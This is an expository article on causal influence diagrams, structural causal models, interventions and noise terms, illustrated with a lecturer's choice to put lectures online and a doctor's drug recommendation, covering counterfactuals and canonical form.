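# Interventions and exogenous noise in causal influence diagrams

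## Influence diagrams, structural models and the meaning of an intervention

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a graph. Its nodes are chance variables, which nobody chooses; decisions, which an agent makes; and utilities, which the agent tries to maximize. The arrows show which variables cause which, and what the agent knows when it decides. Decision analysts first drew influence diagrams to help people choose well. Since 2019, some AI researchers have used the causal version to predict which facts a system trained on a given objective has an incentive to use in its decisions, and which parts of the world it has an incentive to influence.

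Those predictions rest on hypothetical changes. A decision responds to a fact if the decision would have been different had the fact been different and everything else stayed the same. To make this precise, we need to define an *intervention*, which is exactly what changes when one "changes a variable", and we need to specify what stays the same. The second task involves *exogenous variables*, or noise, which are random inputs from outside the model that carry everything about a variable that its modelled causes do not determine.

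*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois et al., 2020) introduces its framework with an example whose three variables and three arrows are enough to illustrate every definition. A lecturer has to decide whether to put a lecture online. The choice affects attendance, since some students will stay at home. It also affects test scores, partly through attendance and partly directly (for example, because students can replay a recording).

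### The ordinary influence diagram

The oldest of these objects is the ordinary influence diagram, which need not be causal at all. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (1995), describe it as a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are decisions and chance variables, together with a probability distribution for each chance node and, optionally, a utility. An arrow into a decision means that the decision-maker will know the variable at its tail when the time comes to choose. An arrow into a chance node has a purely probabilistic meaning. One lists the chance variables in some order, x_1 to x_n, and looks for a set of parents for each (the nodes with arrows into it) such that

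p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1), D) = p(x_i | parents of x_i),

where D stands for all the decisions. A missing arrow is therefore a claim of conditional independence: to someone who already knows the parents, the other earlier variables add no information.

Such a diagram is enough for choosing between the two options. If the lecturer has the right probabilities for attendance and scores under each option, she can compute both expected scores and choose the option with the higher one.

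It is a poor guide to causes, however, as Heckerman and Shachter show with a bet on a coin. You call heads or tails, and someone who does not know your call flips a fair coin. If the diagram leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to the win, because the chance of winning is one half whichever way you call. Yet the bet makes a difference, because on any particular flip one call wins and the other loses. Heckerman and Shachter say that winning is *responsive* to the bet, meaning that in some possible state of the world it would differ between two choices. The probability of winning hides this effect because it averages over the states of the world.

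### Structural causal models and their noise

To keep track of single states of the world one needs a different kind of model. A structural causal model (SCM) moves all the randomness into the exogenous variables and makes everything else deterministic. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, take over the definition that the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave. An SCM has four parts, ⟨E, V, F, P⟩:

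- E, a set of exogenous variables, one for each variable in V;
- V, the endogenous variables, the ones the model is about;
- F, a function for each endogenous variable, which gives its value from the values of its parents and of its own exogenous variable;
- P, a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, under which they are independent of one another.

Suppose a timetabling office assigns the lecture at random to a room with or without a camera, so nobody decides whether it is online. Call the three variables L (online or not), A (attendance, high or low) and T (the average test score). We use invented numbers for illustration. Let L be the toss of a fair coin, ε_L, and let ε_A be a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. Attendance is high when ε_A is at most 8 if the lecture is in the room only, or at most 5 if it is online. The score T is 50, plus 20 if attendance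 is high, plus 5 if the lecture is online, plus ε_T, which is −5 or +5 with equal chance.

Once the three noise values are fixed, nothing else is random. With ε_L = "room only", ε_A = 7 and ε_T = +5, attendance must be high and the average score must be 75. A full setting of the noise, written ε, therefore determines a complete state of the world, and the probability of any event is the total probability of the settings that produce it.

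Everitt and colleagues say only that exogenous variables represent factors that are not in the model. Here ε_A could stand for the weather, a clash with another course, or how late the students were up. The harder requirement is that the exogenous variables be independent. If a flu outbreak empties the lecture hall and also lowers the scores of the students who sit the test, then ε_A and ε_T are dependent and the model does not meet the definition. The usual repair is to add the shared cause to the model as a variable, as Carey and colleagues do with student illness in a larger version of the example. Heckerman and Shachter use "exogenous" more loosely to mean that no decision can affect the variable, and their noise terms may depend on one another.

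### Interventions and potential responses

An intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function and all the exogenous variables unchanged. The result is a new SCM, the *submodel* M_x. In the example, do(L = online) replaces the coin toss with the constant "online". The weather and the rules for attendance and scores do not change. Since the constant does not depend on X's old inputs, the intervention also cuts every arrow into X, and X no longer carries information about its usual causes.

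Replacing the function for X with a constant is the extreme case of an intervention. A *soft intervention* replaces it with another function of the same inputs. For example, if the department sends students a reminder on the morning of the lecture, attendance might be high when ε_A ≤ 9 in the room-only case and when ε_A ≤ 7 in the online case. Attendance still depends on the format and the noise, but through a different function.

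A variable's *potential response* is the value it takes in the submodel with the noise held fixed. A_online is attendance under do(L = online), and A_room is attendance under do(L = room only). When ε_A = 7 and ε_T = +5, A_room is high and A_online is low, while T_room is 75 and T_online is 60. Averaged over the noise, T_room is 66 and T_online is 65, so going online lowers the average score by one point.

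That one-point difference is the net result of two larger effects, which can be separated with a *nested counterfactual*, where the value one sets is itself a potential response. In this case, the lecture stays in the room, but attendance is set to whatever it would have been had the lecture gone online. The resulting score, T_(A_online), averages 50 + 20 × 0.5 = 60. Going online therefore lowers the average score by six points through attendance and raises it by five through the direct path. No lecturer could carry out this operation, since it requires students to behave as if a recording existed when none does. It is still well defined in the model, because the functions and the noise determine the result. Everitt and colleagues also use nested counterfactuals to define when an agent has an *instrumental control incentive*, that is, when it gains or loses through the effect of its decision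 on one particular variable.

### A decision has no function until someone chooses a policy

Everitt and colleagues define a causal influence diagram (CID) as a directed acyclic graph with three kinds of node: structure nodes (the chance variables), decision nodes and utility nodes, which have no outgoing arrows. They assume that the arrows into structure and utility nodes reflect the causal structure of the environment, which an ordinary influence diagram does not assume. Arrows into a decision node still show what the agent observes. When the lecturer makes the choice again in the example, L becomes the decision D and T becomes the utility U.

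The graph alone has no numbers in it. A *structural causal influence model* (SCIM) supplies them, and it too has four parts, ⟨G, E, F, P⟩: the diagram G, an exogenous variable for every node, a set of functions, and a distribution under which the exogenous variables are independent. It looks almost like an SCM. The difference is that F holds a function for every node except the decisions. (The definition in Carey and colleagues carelessly indexes the functions by all the variables; the 2021 paper takes the decisions out explicitly.)

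A SCIM deliberately leaves the decision without a structural function. A *policy* supplies one, giving the decision's value as a function of what the agent observes and the decision's own exogenous variable, ε_D. The agent can use ε_D to randomise. For example, if a lecturer decides by tossing a coin, ε_D represents the result of the toss. Adding a policy π to the SCIM M produces an ordinary SCM, M_π. The definitions of intervention and potential response apply only once the policy has been added, because they are defined for SCMs.

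The following case shows why this matters. In Carey and colleagues' example, the lecturer knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance. Suppose graduate students tend to turn up even when there is a recording, so that when there are many of them, attendance under the online option is high up to ε_A = 7 rather than 5, while the threshold for the room-only option stays at 8. With few graduate students, the room-only lecture is better, 66 to 65, as before. With many, the online lecture is better, 69 to 66, so the optimal policy is to go online exactly when there are many graduate students.

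Suppose a term has few graduate students, and we ask whether the lecture would have gone online had there been many. The answer is yes under the optimal policy and no under the policy "never online". If no policy has been chosen, the question has no answer, because the model's only connection between the number of graduate students and the decision is an arrow that marks what the lecturer knows. The effect of one chance variable on another can also depend on the policy if a decision lies between them. Under the optimal policy, the intervention do(graduate students = many) moves the lecture online and so lowers the chance of high attendance from 80 to 70 per cent, but under "never online" the chance stays at 80 per cent.

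Interventions on the decision itself depend less on the policy. Since do(D = online) replaces the policy with a constant, attendance and scores are the same whichever policy it replaced. Comparing them with what would have happened under the agent's own choice still requires the policy, and incentive analysis routinely makes that comparison. It usually takes optimal policies, those that maximise expected total utility, as the baseline. For instance, a variable has a *response incentive* if every optimal policy responds to it. In the example, the number of graduate students has a response incentive.

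### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, sort causal questions into three layers, which they name after Pearl, and use driving a car as their running example. The first layer is about what one observes, P(y | x), such as what an observation tells us about the state of the road. The second is about what happens if one acts, P(y | do(x)), such as whether braking hard will avoid an accident. The third is about what would have happened in this very case, given what did happen, P(y_x | x′, y′), such as whether it was the hard braking that prevented the accident.

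The probability of high attendance can differ between lectures observed to be online and lectures put online by intervention. Suppose half of all terms have many graduate students and the lecturer follows the optimal policy. Her records then show high attendance at 70 per cent of online lectures, all of which had many graduate students in the class. If the university ordered her to put all lectures online, only 60 per cent would have high attendance, the average of 70 per cent for classes with many graduate students and 50 per cent for the others. Calculating the 60 per cent figure requires knowing which arrows are causal, but not the structural functions. The causal graph and the probabilities of each variable given its parents are enough.

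It is harder to say what would have happened in a particular case. In the model without graduate students, suppose the lecture went online and attendance was low, and we want to know whether attendance would have been high in the room. We first use what happened to narrow down the possible values of the noise. We then replace the function for the decision and recompute attendance with the narrowed noise. The table shows the attendance rule used so far beside a rival rule.

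| ε_A | Room only (both rules) | Online, first rule | Online, rival rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | high | high | low |
| 6 to 8 | high | low | high |
| 9 or 10 | low | low | high |

Under the first rule, low attendance online means that ε_A was between 6 and 10. The room would have been full in three of those five equally likely cases, so the answer is 60 per cent. Under the rival rule, low attendance online means that ε_A was between 1 and 5, and the answer is 100 per cent. Yet both rules give high attendance with probability 80 per cent in the room and 50 per cent online, so no experiment could distinguish them, however many lectures were randomised. The rival rule is a little odd, since it includes classes that fill the hall only when a recording exists, but it is not absurd, because students might watch the recording first and then come to ask questions.

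So the structural functions are useful for counterfactual questions about a particular case, but there they contain information that the data cannot supply. Some statisticians think this is a reason to avoid them. Dawid (2024), in *What Is a Causal Graph?*, surveys the ways of giving a causal graph a meaning. He finds it cleanest to add nodes that indicate whether someone intervenes and that have no probability distribution of their own. Dawid (2014) had already called an approach without potential responses or deterministic functions more straightforward, both philosophically and mathematically. He has a strong case when the aim is to predict the effects of actions. Heckerman and Shachter agree that an ordinary influence diagram is adequate for making decisions, and they introduce the more elaborate form because the ordinary one is not adequate for counterfactuals.

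Incentive analysis uses counterfactual definitions, so it cannot adopt Dawid's solution as easily. A policy responds to X if D_x(ε) differs from D(ε) for some intervention do(X = x) and some ε, with the same ε in both terms. This compares two versions of the same world, so it is meaningful only once we specify which function changed and which noise stayed fixed. Someone therefore has to supply the functions, and where two sets of functions fit the same data, the result may depend on which set is chosen.

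### Where the formalism came from

Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date the invention of influence diagrams to the mid-1970s and recall that a single diagram replaced awkward work with decision trees. Their original paper, *Influence Diagrams*, offered a way to describe a problem so that a computer could process it and people with little technical training could read it. Computer scientists took less notice of the diagrams, and Pearl (2005), in *Influence Diagrams—Historical and Personal Perspectives*, blames their lack of formal foundations, which Bayesian networks had from the start.

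In 1990 Howard proposed a canonical form, in which every variable that a decision can affect is a deterministic function of its causes and of noise that no decision can affect. He proposed it because analysts could not compute the value of knowing a decision's result in advance, since nobody can observe that result before making the decision, but they could compute the value of knowing the noise. In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter's *A Decision-Based View of Causality* used the name "causal influence diagram" for a diagram in which decisions cannot change a variable's value once its parents are fixed. Their 1995 paper generalised Howard's form and showed how to translate between it and Pearl's structural equations. Philip Dawid's "functional influence diagram" of 2002 combined functions, noise and decisions without functions in one model. Everitt and colleagues credit Dawid with originally proposing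 the model, which they renamed the structural causal influence model (SCIM), mainly because "structural causal model" had become the more common term.

In a SCIM, every variable is deterministic given its noise, whereas Howard's form requires only the variables downstream of a decision to be deterministic. Carey and colleagues need the stronger requirement because response incentives concern changes upstream of the decision, in the things that an agent might react to.

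The application to AI began with preprints in 2019. Their first definitions of incentives were based on what an agent would gain if it could set a variable at will. These were too broad, since they gave a chess program an "intervention incentive" on its opponent's immediate resignation, which it had no means of causing. The definitions of 2020 and 2021 used potential responses to include only what the agent's own decision can affect. Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, note that the "control incentives" of the earlier papers are now called instrumental control incentives, and that "observation" and "intervention" incentives have returned to their classical names, value of information and value of control. They also report applications to reward tampering (an agent interfering with the process that rewards it) and to games with several players, as well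 as a software library, PyCID. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the SCIM with limits on what an agent may choose and with input variables that have no probability distribution, so that modellers can join small models into larger ones.

### Two questions for any model

A SCIM is a mathematical object, so the definitions above hold whether or not its variables correspond to anything real. To learn about an actual system from a SCIM, we need to ask what the noise represents and what real operation the intervention describes.

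The lecturer can easily carry out do(D = online) by uploading a file, which cannot alter the weather, the timetable or the students' sleep, the factors that make up ε_A. It is harder to carry out do(A = high). Carey and colleagues ask the reader to imagine that the lecturer has magical control over attendance. In practice she would have to take a register or give out free lunches, and it is not obvious that she would then be intervening only on attendance.

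## A doctor's recommendation: building the canonical form

A doctor can encourage a patient to take a drug but cannot force him to. The doctor recommends the drug or recommends against it (r), the patient takes it or does not (t), and he recovers or does not (c, for "cured"). Heckerman and Shachter used this example in 1995 to define cause, intervention and noise in simpler terms. Pearl had treated noise and interventions as primitives, which are used without being defined, and other writers had treated cause the same way. Heckerman and Shachter wanted to start from less disputed concepts, so they used those of decision theory.

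### Acts, consequences and states of the world

Their primitives come from the statistician Leonard Savage, who explained them in 1954 with an omelette. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and you have to decide what to do with a sixth, unbroken one. The possible *acts* are to break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The *consequence* is what happens to you as a result. If you break the egg into the bowl, you get a six-egg omelette if it is good and lose the other five eggs if it is bad. Using the saucer protects the five eggs, but you have to wash it. Throwing the egg away leaves a five-egg omelette either way, though you may have wasted a good egg. The condition of the egg is the *state of the world*, which Savage defines as a description of the world that omits nothing relevant.

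An act and a state of the world together determine the consequence, so you are unsure of an act's consequence only because you are unsure of the state.

The doctor cannot observe the state of the world as she could check an egg by cracking it. The state now includes what her patient would do, and how he would fare, under each of two recommendations, and she will give only one. Heckerman and Shachter trace the idea of an unobservable state to Jerzy Neyman, who in 1923 worked out how to estimate the difference between the yields of several crops on the same plot when only one had grown there.

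With a acts and k possible consequences, there are at most k^a states, since each state assigns one consequence to each act. The doctor has two acts, and there are four possible consequences (the patient takes the drug or not, and is cured or not), which makes 4² = 16 states. In one of them, the patient takes the drug and recovers if she recommends it, and does neither if she recommends against it. Sixteen states are enough for these acts and consequences, although one could describe the patient in much finer detail, including the chemistry of his tissues.

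### What the decision can change

Write X[S, D] for the value of X in state S under act D. Responsiveness, which the coin bet introduced, then means that X[S, D₁] ≠ X[S, D₂] for some possible state S and some pair of acts. Both t and c are responsive to r, while the patient's genotype is not. (A response incentive, in the sense of the previous section, runs the other way: as Everitt and colleagues point out, responsiveness is about whether the decision affects X, and a response incentive is about whether X affects the decision.)

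Nobody can observe a responsive variable before making the decision. The doctor may well know whether the patient was taking the drug last week, but that is a different variable from whether he takes it after hearing her advice.

The more useful notion is a conditional one. X is *unresponsive to D in states limited by Y* if, in every possible state of the world and for any two acts,

Y[S, D₁] = Y[S, D₂] implies X[S, D₁] = X[S, D₂].

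In the example, c is unresponsive to r in states limited by t. This means that if the doctor's recommendation would not change whether the patient takes the drug, it would not change his health either. This rules out four of the sixteen states, such as the one where he takes the drug either way but recovers only if she recommended it. That state is logically possible, since a patient might do better on a drug his doctor believes in, so the condition is a medical assumption. Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, from whom Heckerman and Shachter adapted the story, call it the exclusion restriction.

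A set of variables C are *causes* of x with respect to the decisions D if C is a minimal set such that x is unresponsive to D in states limited by C. Recovery (c) responds to the doctor's advice (r), but not once we hold fixed whether the patient takes the drug (t), so t is a cause of c with respect to r. The set {r} also meets the definition, so a variable can have more than one set of causes.

Causes are defined with respect to a set of decisions, and Heckerman and Shachter prove that any chance variable among the causes must itself be responsive to those decisions. If the doctor can only give advice, the patient's genotype is therefore not a cause of anything, however strongly it influences his reaction to drugs and doctors. If we add a decision v about retroviral therapy, which could alter the gene, then r and the genotype together are causes of t with respect to {r, v}. The therapy need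 not be available or even possible, as long as we specify the change we have in mind.

That is an odd way to talk about genes. Heckerman and Shachter defended it in 1994 by arguing that recognising a cause has no benefit unless we can intervene. *A Definition and Graphical Representation for Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), the conference version of the 1995 work, adds that the definition saves work because nobody has to find a causal explanation for every correlation in the model. I think this is right for the doctor. She can record that genotype and recovery are correlated without settling why, since her advice does not depend on the answer.

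### Direct and atomic interventions

A set of decisions is a *direct intervention* on X if X is responsive to it and every other variable is unresponsive to it in states limited by X. That is, the decisions affect the other variables only through X. The doctor's advice is a direct intervention on t.

She could also pay the patient to take the drug. If a small payment persuades him and does nothing else, it too is a direct intervention on t. He might use a large payment to buy better health care, and the payment would then affect his recovery by a second route. Giving him the drug without his knowledge is a direct intervention on t if the drug works chemically and has no placebo effect, but not if it works only because patients believe in it, since secrecy removes that belief. Heckerman and Shachter also consider forcing him to take the drug, which is not a direct intervention if the use of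 force makes him worse.

An *atomic intervention* on X, written x̂, is a direct intervention whose only options are set(x) for each value x of X, which makes X take that value, and *idle*, which leaves X alone. The doctor's advice is not atomic, since some patients ignore it. Secretly injecting the drug, together with some secret way of withholding it, would be nearly atomic.

Unlike the operation do(X = x), an atomic intervention is itself a decision in the model, so some actual procedure has to qualify as one, and for some variables none does. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (Heckerman, 2013) gives the example of making a car's battery fail. You could blow up the car, but this would also empty the fuel tank. Pouring the battery fluid on the ground qualifies because its only side effects are those of a dead battery.

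Pearl's framework left this judgement to the modeller's understanding of cause and effect. Heckerman and Shachter reduce it to questions of the form "if this did not change, would that?" They say from experience that decision-makers answer such questions comfortably, but offer no study. Their definitions refer to what the decision-maker believes, so two doctors with different views about placebos can both apply the definition correctly and still disagree about whether an injection is atomic.

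### Mapping variables

Sixteen numbered states are awkward to reason with. It helps to break the state of the world into parts, each of which says how one variable depends on others. These parts are *mapping variables*. The mapping variable t(r) has as its values the possible ways in which taking the drug could depend on the recommendation:

| Value of t(r) | If advised to take it | If advised against it |
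|---|---|---|
| complier | takes it | does not |
| defier | does not | takes it |
| always taker | takes it | takes it |
| never taker | does not | does not |

Once we know r and t(r), we know t. So, given the advice, all the uncertainty about t is uncertainty about what kind of patient this is.

In *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a 1994 conference paper, Balke and Pearl (2013) construct the same object and call it a response-function variable. They start instead with a noise term ε, which may be as rich as one likes. For the patient, it might include his fear of side effects, his opinion of the doctor and whether he can get to the pharmacy. For any given value of ε, t is a function of r. Since there are only four functions from two recommendations to two actions, we can sort the values of ε into four groups and keep only the name of the group, without losing anything that could affect t.

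In the lecturer example from the previous section, the first rule divides the ten values of ε_A into three groups. The hall fills with or without a recording for the first group, only without a recording for the second, and never for the third. These groups become the three values of a mapping variable, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The rival rule assigns the same three probabilities to a different set of functions.

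You can sometimes observe a mapping variable directly. In Heckerman's example, the variable describes how a car's movement depends on whether it starts. You watch the car before and after you start it, and if it never moves, a parking attendant may have clamped a wheel. With a patient, you can usually try only one recommendation, and seeing its result excludes only two of the four values of t(r). A further question is whether any amount of data can determine how common the remaining values are.

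### The patient who always takes the drug

Recovery should also have a mapping variable, c(t), whose values would be *helped* (recovers only with the drug), *hurt* (recovers only without it), *always cured* and *never cured*. But nobody chooses its argument, t, and this causes a problem.

An always taker may recover under both recommendations. He is "always cured" if he would also have recovered without the drug, and "helped" if he would not. In Savage's framework, the state of the world and the act must determine every variable in the model. This patient's state consists of what happens under two acts, and he takes the drug under both, so his state doesn't determine whether he would recover without it. So c(t) is undefined for him, not just unknown. It is also undefined for never takers, because they don't take the drug under either act.

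Heckerman and Shachter solve the problem by adding an atomic intervention t̂ to the list of decisions. Secretly giving or withholding the drug would be one such intervention, though the doctor need not be able to do this. Once t̂ is included, each state of the world must specify what would happen to an always taker if t were set to "no", so c(t) has a definite value in every state. This splits the always takers who recover into those the drug helped and those who would have recovered anyway. Without t̂, there are twelve possible states: four kinds of complier, four of defier, two of always taker and two of never taker. With t̂, there are sixteen, one for each combination of t(r) and c(t).

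So the meaning of a noise term can depend on an intervention. When we say that how this patient would react to the drug was a fact about him before the doctor spoke, we already assume that something could have changed whether he took the drug while leaving everything else alone.

Heckerman and Shachter also prove that X is unresponsive to the decisions in states limited by Y exactly when the mapping variable X(Y) is unresponsive to them. Roughly, if the decisions affect X only through Y, they do not affect how X depends on Y. For example, the doctor can change whether a patient takes the drug, but not what the drug would do to him.

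### The algorithm

An influence diagram is in *canonical form* if it meets two conditions:

1. Every chance variable that is responsive to the decisions is a descendant of a decision.
2. Every chance variable that is a descendant of a decision is deterministic given its parents.

The diagram of the coin bet without the coin fails the first condition, because winning responds to the bet but no arrow connects them. The ordinary diagram of the doctor's problem, with an arrow from r to t and probabilities at t and c, fails the second condition. Heckerman and Shachter give a procedure that repairs any such diagram. It works as follows for the doctor's problem with the genotype g included.

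**Step 1.** Draw a node for every decision and chance variable: r, t̂, g, t and c.

**Step 2** puts the chance variables in order, with the unresponsive ones first. No decision here can change g, so the order is g, t, c.

**Step 3.** For each responsive variable in turn, we find a set of causes among the decisions and the earlier variables, add the corresponding mapping variable, and make the responsive variable a deterministic function of its causes and the mapping variable. The causes of t are r and t̂, so we add t(r, t̂). The cause of c is t, so we add c(t). The mapping variable t(r, t̂) still has only four values, because t̂ alone determines t unless t̂ is idle.

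**Step 4.** We decide which of the unresponsive variables, now g, t(r, t̂) and c(t), are independent of one another. If we think the gene affects both how patients respond to advice and how they respond to the drug, we draw arrows from g to both mapping variables. If we also think the gene is the only thing connecting these responses, we draw no arrow between the mapping variables.

Step 3 can always be completed. If there is no better set of causes, the decisions themselves can serve as the causes, because every variable is trivially unresponsive to the decisions once they are held fixed.

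Ronald Howard's original version, *Howard canonical form*, allows only decisions as arguments of a mapping variable. For the doctor this means using t(r) and c(r), where c(r) describes how recovery depends on the advice. This avoids the trouble with always takers and needs no t̂, but it hides the structure of the problem. For an always taker, c(r) must be constant, so the assumption that advice works only through the drug becomes a list of combinations with probability zero. In the version with c(t), the missing arrow from r to c expresses the same assumption.

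Howard wanted the canonical form so that he could calculate the value of information. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 60 per cent of patients are compliers, 20 per cent are always takers and 20 per cent are never takers, with no defiers. Suppose also that the drug helps 50 per cent of patients and hurts 10 per cent, that 20 per cent recover with or without it and 20 per cent never recover, and that t(r) and c(t) are independent. A patient who takes the drug then recovers with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and a patient who doesn't take it recovers with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. If the doctor recommends the drug, 80 per cent of patients take it, and the probability of recovery is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If she recommends against it, only the always takers take it, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38.

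The doctor cannot learn c before she gives her advice, but she might learn something about c(t), for example from a blood test. If she knew c(t) exactly, she would advise against the drug for the 10 per cent of patients it hurts. Then 80 per cent of them would not take it, instead of 20 per cent, so the overall chance of recovery would rise by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, to 0.68. No test of how patients react to the drug could raise it by more. Knowing t(r) alone would not help her, since recommending the drug is best for compliers and makes no difference to anyone else.

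### Pearl's noise term is a mapping variable

In Pearl's framework, every variable x has an atomic intervention x̂ and satisfies an equation

x = f_x(parents of x, x̂, ε_x),

where ε_x is an exogenous random disturbance and f_x returns whatever value x̂ sets. Heckerman and Shachter's Theorem 6 derives equations of this kind from their own definitions. Suppose that the decisions consist of exactly one atomic intervention for each chance variable, and that for each x, its parents in the graph together with x̂ are causes of x with respect to those decisions. Then

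x = f_x(parents of x, x̂, x(parents of x, x̂)).

The mapping variable has the same position as ε_x in Pearl's model. Proving this only requires running the algorithm with the variables in an order consistent with the graph.

This defines the noise as the way in which x would depend on its causes, rather than as a residue of unnamed factors, and "exogenous" as unresponsive to the decisions. Heckerman and Shachter observe in a footnote that Pearl seems to require only that the disturbances be probabilistically independent of the interventions, although a careful reading suggests that they must also be unresponsive.

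The bet on a coin shows why it is not enough for noise to be independent of the decision. If the coin is fair, winning is independent of the call. Suppose a modeller therefore treats winning as the noise and writes the face of the coin as a function of the call and the noise, so that the coin matches the call exactly when the noise is "win". This equation gives the right probability for every combination of call and face. But if we hold the noise fixed and change the call from heads to tails, the equation implies that the coin lands the other way up. This is wrong because the call affects whether the bet is won, so winning should not have been held fixed. The modeller can avoid this mistake by asking whether each noise term would have been the same had we chosen differently, which cannot be determined from frequencies alone.

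Conversely, one can write any canonical-form diagram as a set of Pearl's equations by leaving the atomic interventions on chance variables idle and forbidding the idle option for decisions. The one difficulty is that mapping variables can be dependent on one another, which Pearl does not allow for disturbances.

### If the doctor had advised against it

A doctor recommended a drug to her patient, and he took it and recovered. What is the chance that he would have recovered if she had advised against it?

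The 0.38 chance applies to a patient about whom we know nothing, but we know a good deal about this one, so it doesn't answer the question. Heckerman and Shachter described a method for such questions in 1994 and applied it to the doctor's example the following year. We make a second copy of the decisions and of every variable that responds to them, keeping the same deterministic functions. The originals r, t and c describe what happened, and the copies r′, t′ and c′ describe what would have happened. The decisions cannot change the unresponsive variables, so we do not copy them, and both halves of the diagram share a single t(r) and a single c(t). Then we enter what we know (r = take, t = yes, c = yes), set r′ = don't take, leave t̂ and its copy idle, and calculate the probability of c′.

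When the doctor recommends the drug, only compliers and always takers take it, and of those, only the "helped" and the "always cured" recover. That leaves four combinations, so the calculation with the numbers above fits in a small table.

| t(r) | c(t) | Probability beforehand | Recovers if advised against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| complier | helped | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | no |
| complier | always cured | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | yes |
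| always taker | helped | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | yes |
| always taker | always cured | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | yes |

The four probabilities add up to 0.56, the probability of what we observed. A complier whom the drug helps would not have taken it and would have stayed ill. A complier who is always cured would not have taken it either, but would have recovered. The always takers would have taken the drug anyway and recovered. So the probability that the patient would still have recovered is (0.12 + 0.10 + 0.04) / 0.56 = 0.26 / 0.56, or about 0.46.

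The figure is higher than 0.38 because the evidence rules out the patients with the worst prospects, the "never cured", who are a fifth of the population. The evidence also makes it more likely that this patient is an always taker (25 per cent, up from 20) and that he would have recovered anyway (about 29 per cent, up from 20). An ordinary influence diagram cannot represent these conclusions. It includes the probability of recovery given the drug, but no variable that keeps the same value in what happened and what might have happened. Balke and Pearl use the same construction, with response-function variables that two networks share.

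Heckerman and Shachter point out that one can often turn a counterfactual into a forecast, which gives the doctor a way to check the 0.46. Suppose that the illness returns a year later and that neither t(r) nor c(t) has changed. If the doctor now advises against the drug, the patient's chance of recovery is 0.46, and she could check this figure with enough returning patients. The forecast depends heavily on the assumption of no change, though. A patient who got well on his doctor's advice may trust her more the second time, and an always taker may have become a complier.

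### When the noise terms depend on one another

So far t(r) and c(t) have been independent, but in a real clinic they might well not be. The doctor's problem has the same structure as a clinical trial in which patients do not always take the treatment assigned to them. Balke and Pearl discuss such trials and warn that the patients who ignore their assignment may be the ones who would have reacted badly, or well.

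Suppose, as an extreme case, that a fifth of patients carry a gene that makes them take the drug whatever the doctor says and recover whether or not they take it. Among the rest, 75 per cent are compliers and 25 per cent never takers, while the drug helps 62.5 per cent, hurts 12.5 per cent and does nothing for the remaining 25 per cent, who stay ill. These proportions keep the overall frequency of each kind of patient the same as before and change only which kinds occur together.

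The patient who was advised to take the drug, took it and recovered is either a carrier (probability 0.2) or a complier whom the drug helped (0.8 × 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.375). Only a carrier would have recovered if the doctor had advised against the drug, so the probability that this patient would have done so is 0.2 / 0.575, about 0.35 instead of 0.46.

The dependence also misleads anyone who compares patients who took the drug with those who did not. If everybody were given the drug, 70 per cent would still recover, and if nobody were, 30 per cent would, a difference of 40 points. But among patients whom the doctor advised to take it, about 72 per cent of the takers recover and 12.5 per cent of the others, a difference of nearly 60 points. This difference is larger because the takers include all the carriers, who would have recovered anyway.

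Canonical form can accommodate this, because in step 4 of the algorithm the modeler identifies which unresponsive variables are independent and can leave these two dependent. Balke and Pearl likewise allow an edge between two response-function variables and give the pair a joint distribution. A SCIM does not allow such an edge, so whatever connects the doctor's two mapping variables has to become a variable in the model, as in the lecture example when flu affected both attendance and scores.

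Heckerman uses a circuit with two buffers in series to show how to remove dependence between noise terms. Each buffer may work normally, invert its input, or be stuck at zero or one, and the noise terms are these conditions. If overheating can ruin both buffers at once, the noise terms are dependent. Adding temperature to the model, so that each buffer's output depends on its input and on the temperature, makes the remaining noise terms independent. He notes that this may create another problem, because the added variable may be impossible to observe.

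The repair also makes the mapping variables larger. With the gene as a parent, the mapping variable for t is no longer t(r) but t(r, g), which says what the patient would do for each combination of advice and genotype. There are four combinations with two possible actions for each, so t(r, g) has 2⁴ = 16 values where t(r) had four, and c(t, g) has 16 as well. Heckerman and Shachter count how many probabilities each representation needs when all the variables have two values:

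| Representation | What needs probabilities | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical form, with the gene | g; then t(r) and c(t) for each value of g | 1 + 2×3 + 2×3 = 13 |
| Balke and Pearl's model, without the gene | t(r) and c(t) jointly | 4×4 − 1 = 15 |
| Pearl's equations, with the gene and independent noise | g, t(r, g) and c(t, g) | 1 + 15 + 15 = 31 |

They take this as evidence that canonical form is the more efficient representation. But it needs only slightly fewer probabilities than the second row (13 instead of 15), and the reduction comes from assuming that a single two-valued gene explains the dependence between t(r) and c(t). The smaller model is wrong if that assumption is wrong, whereas the 15 probabilities can describe any dependence between t(r) and c(t).

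The gap between 13 and 31 arises because the larger, independent-noise model specifies counterfactuals that canonical form leaves out. In the example with carriers, canonical form specifies that carriers are always takers and that 75 per cent of other patients are compliers. The independent-noise model must also specify what each carrier would have done without the gene. Because the noise is independent of g, the model implies that 75 per cent of carriers would have been compliers, a claim that may be false and that the doctor does not need.

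We can also make the noise independent in a purely formal way, whatever the dependence, by inventing a variable whose values are the pairs of t(r) and c(t) and making it a parent of both t and c. But the model then contains a node on which we can formally intervene, even though no real procedure corresponds to that intervention. The temperature of a circuit and a patient's genotype are better candidates for the common parent, because we have some idea of what it would mean to change them.

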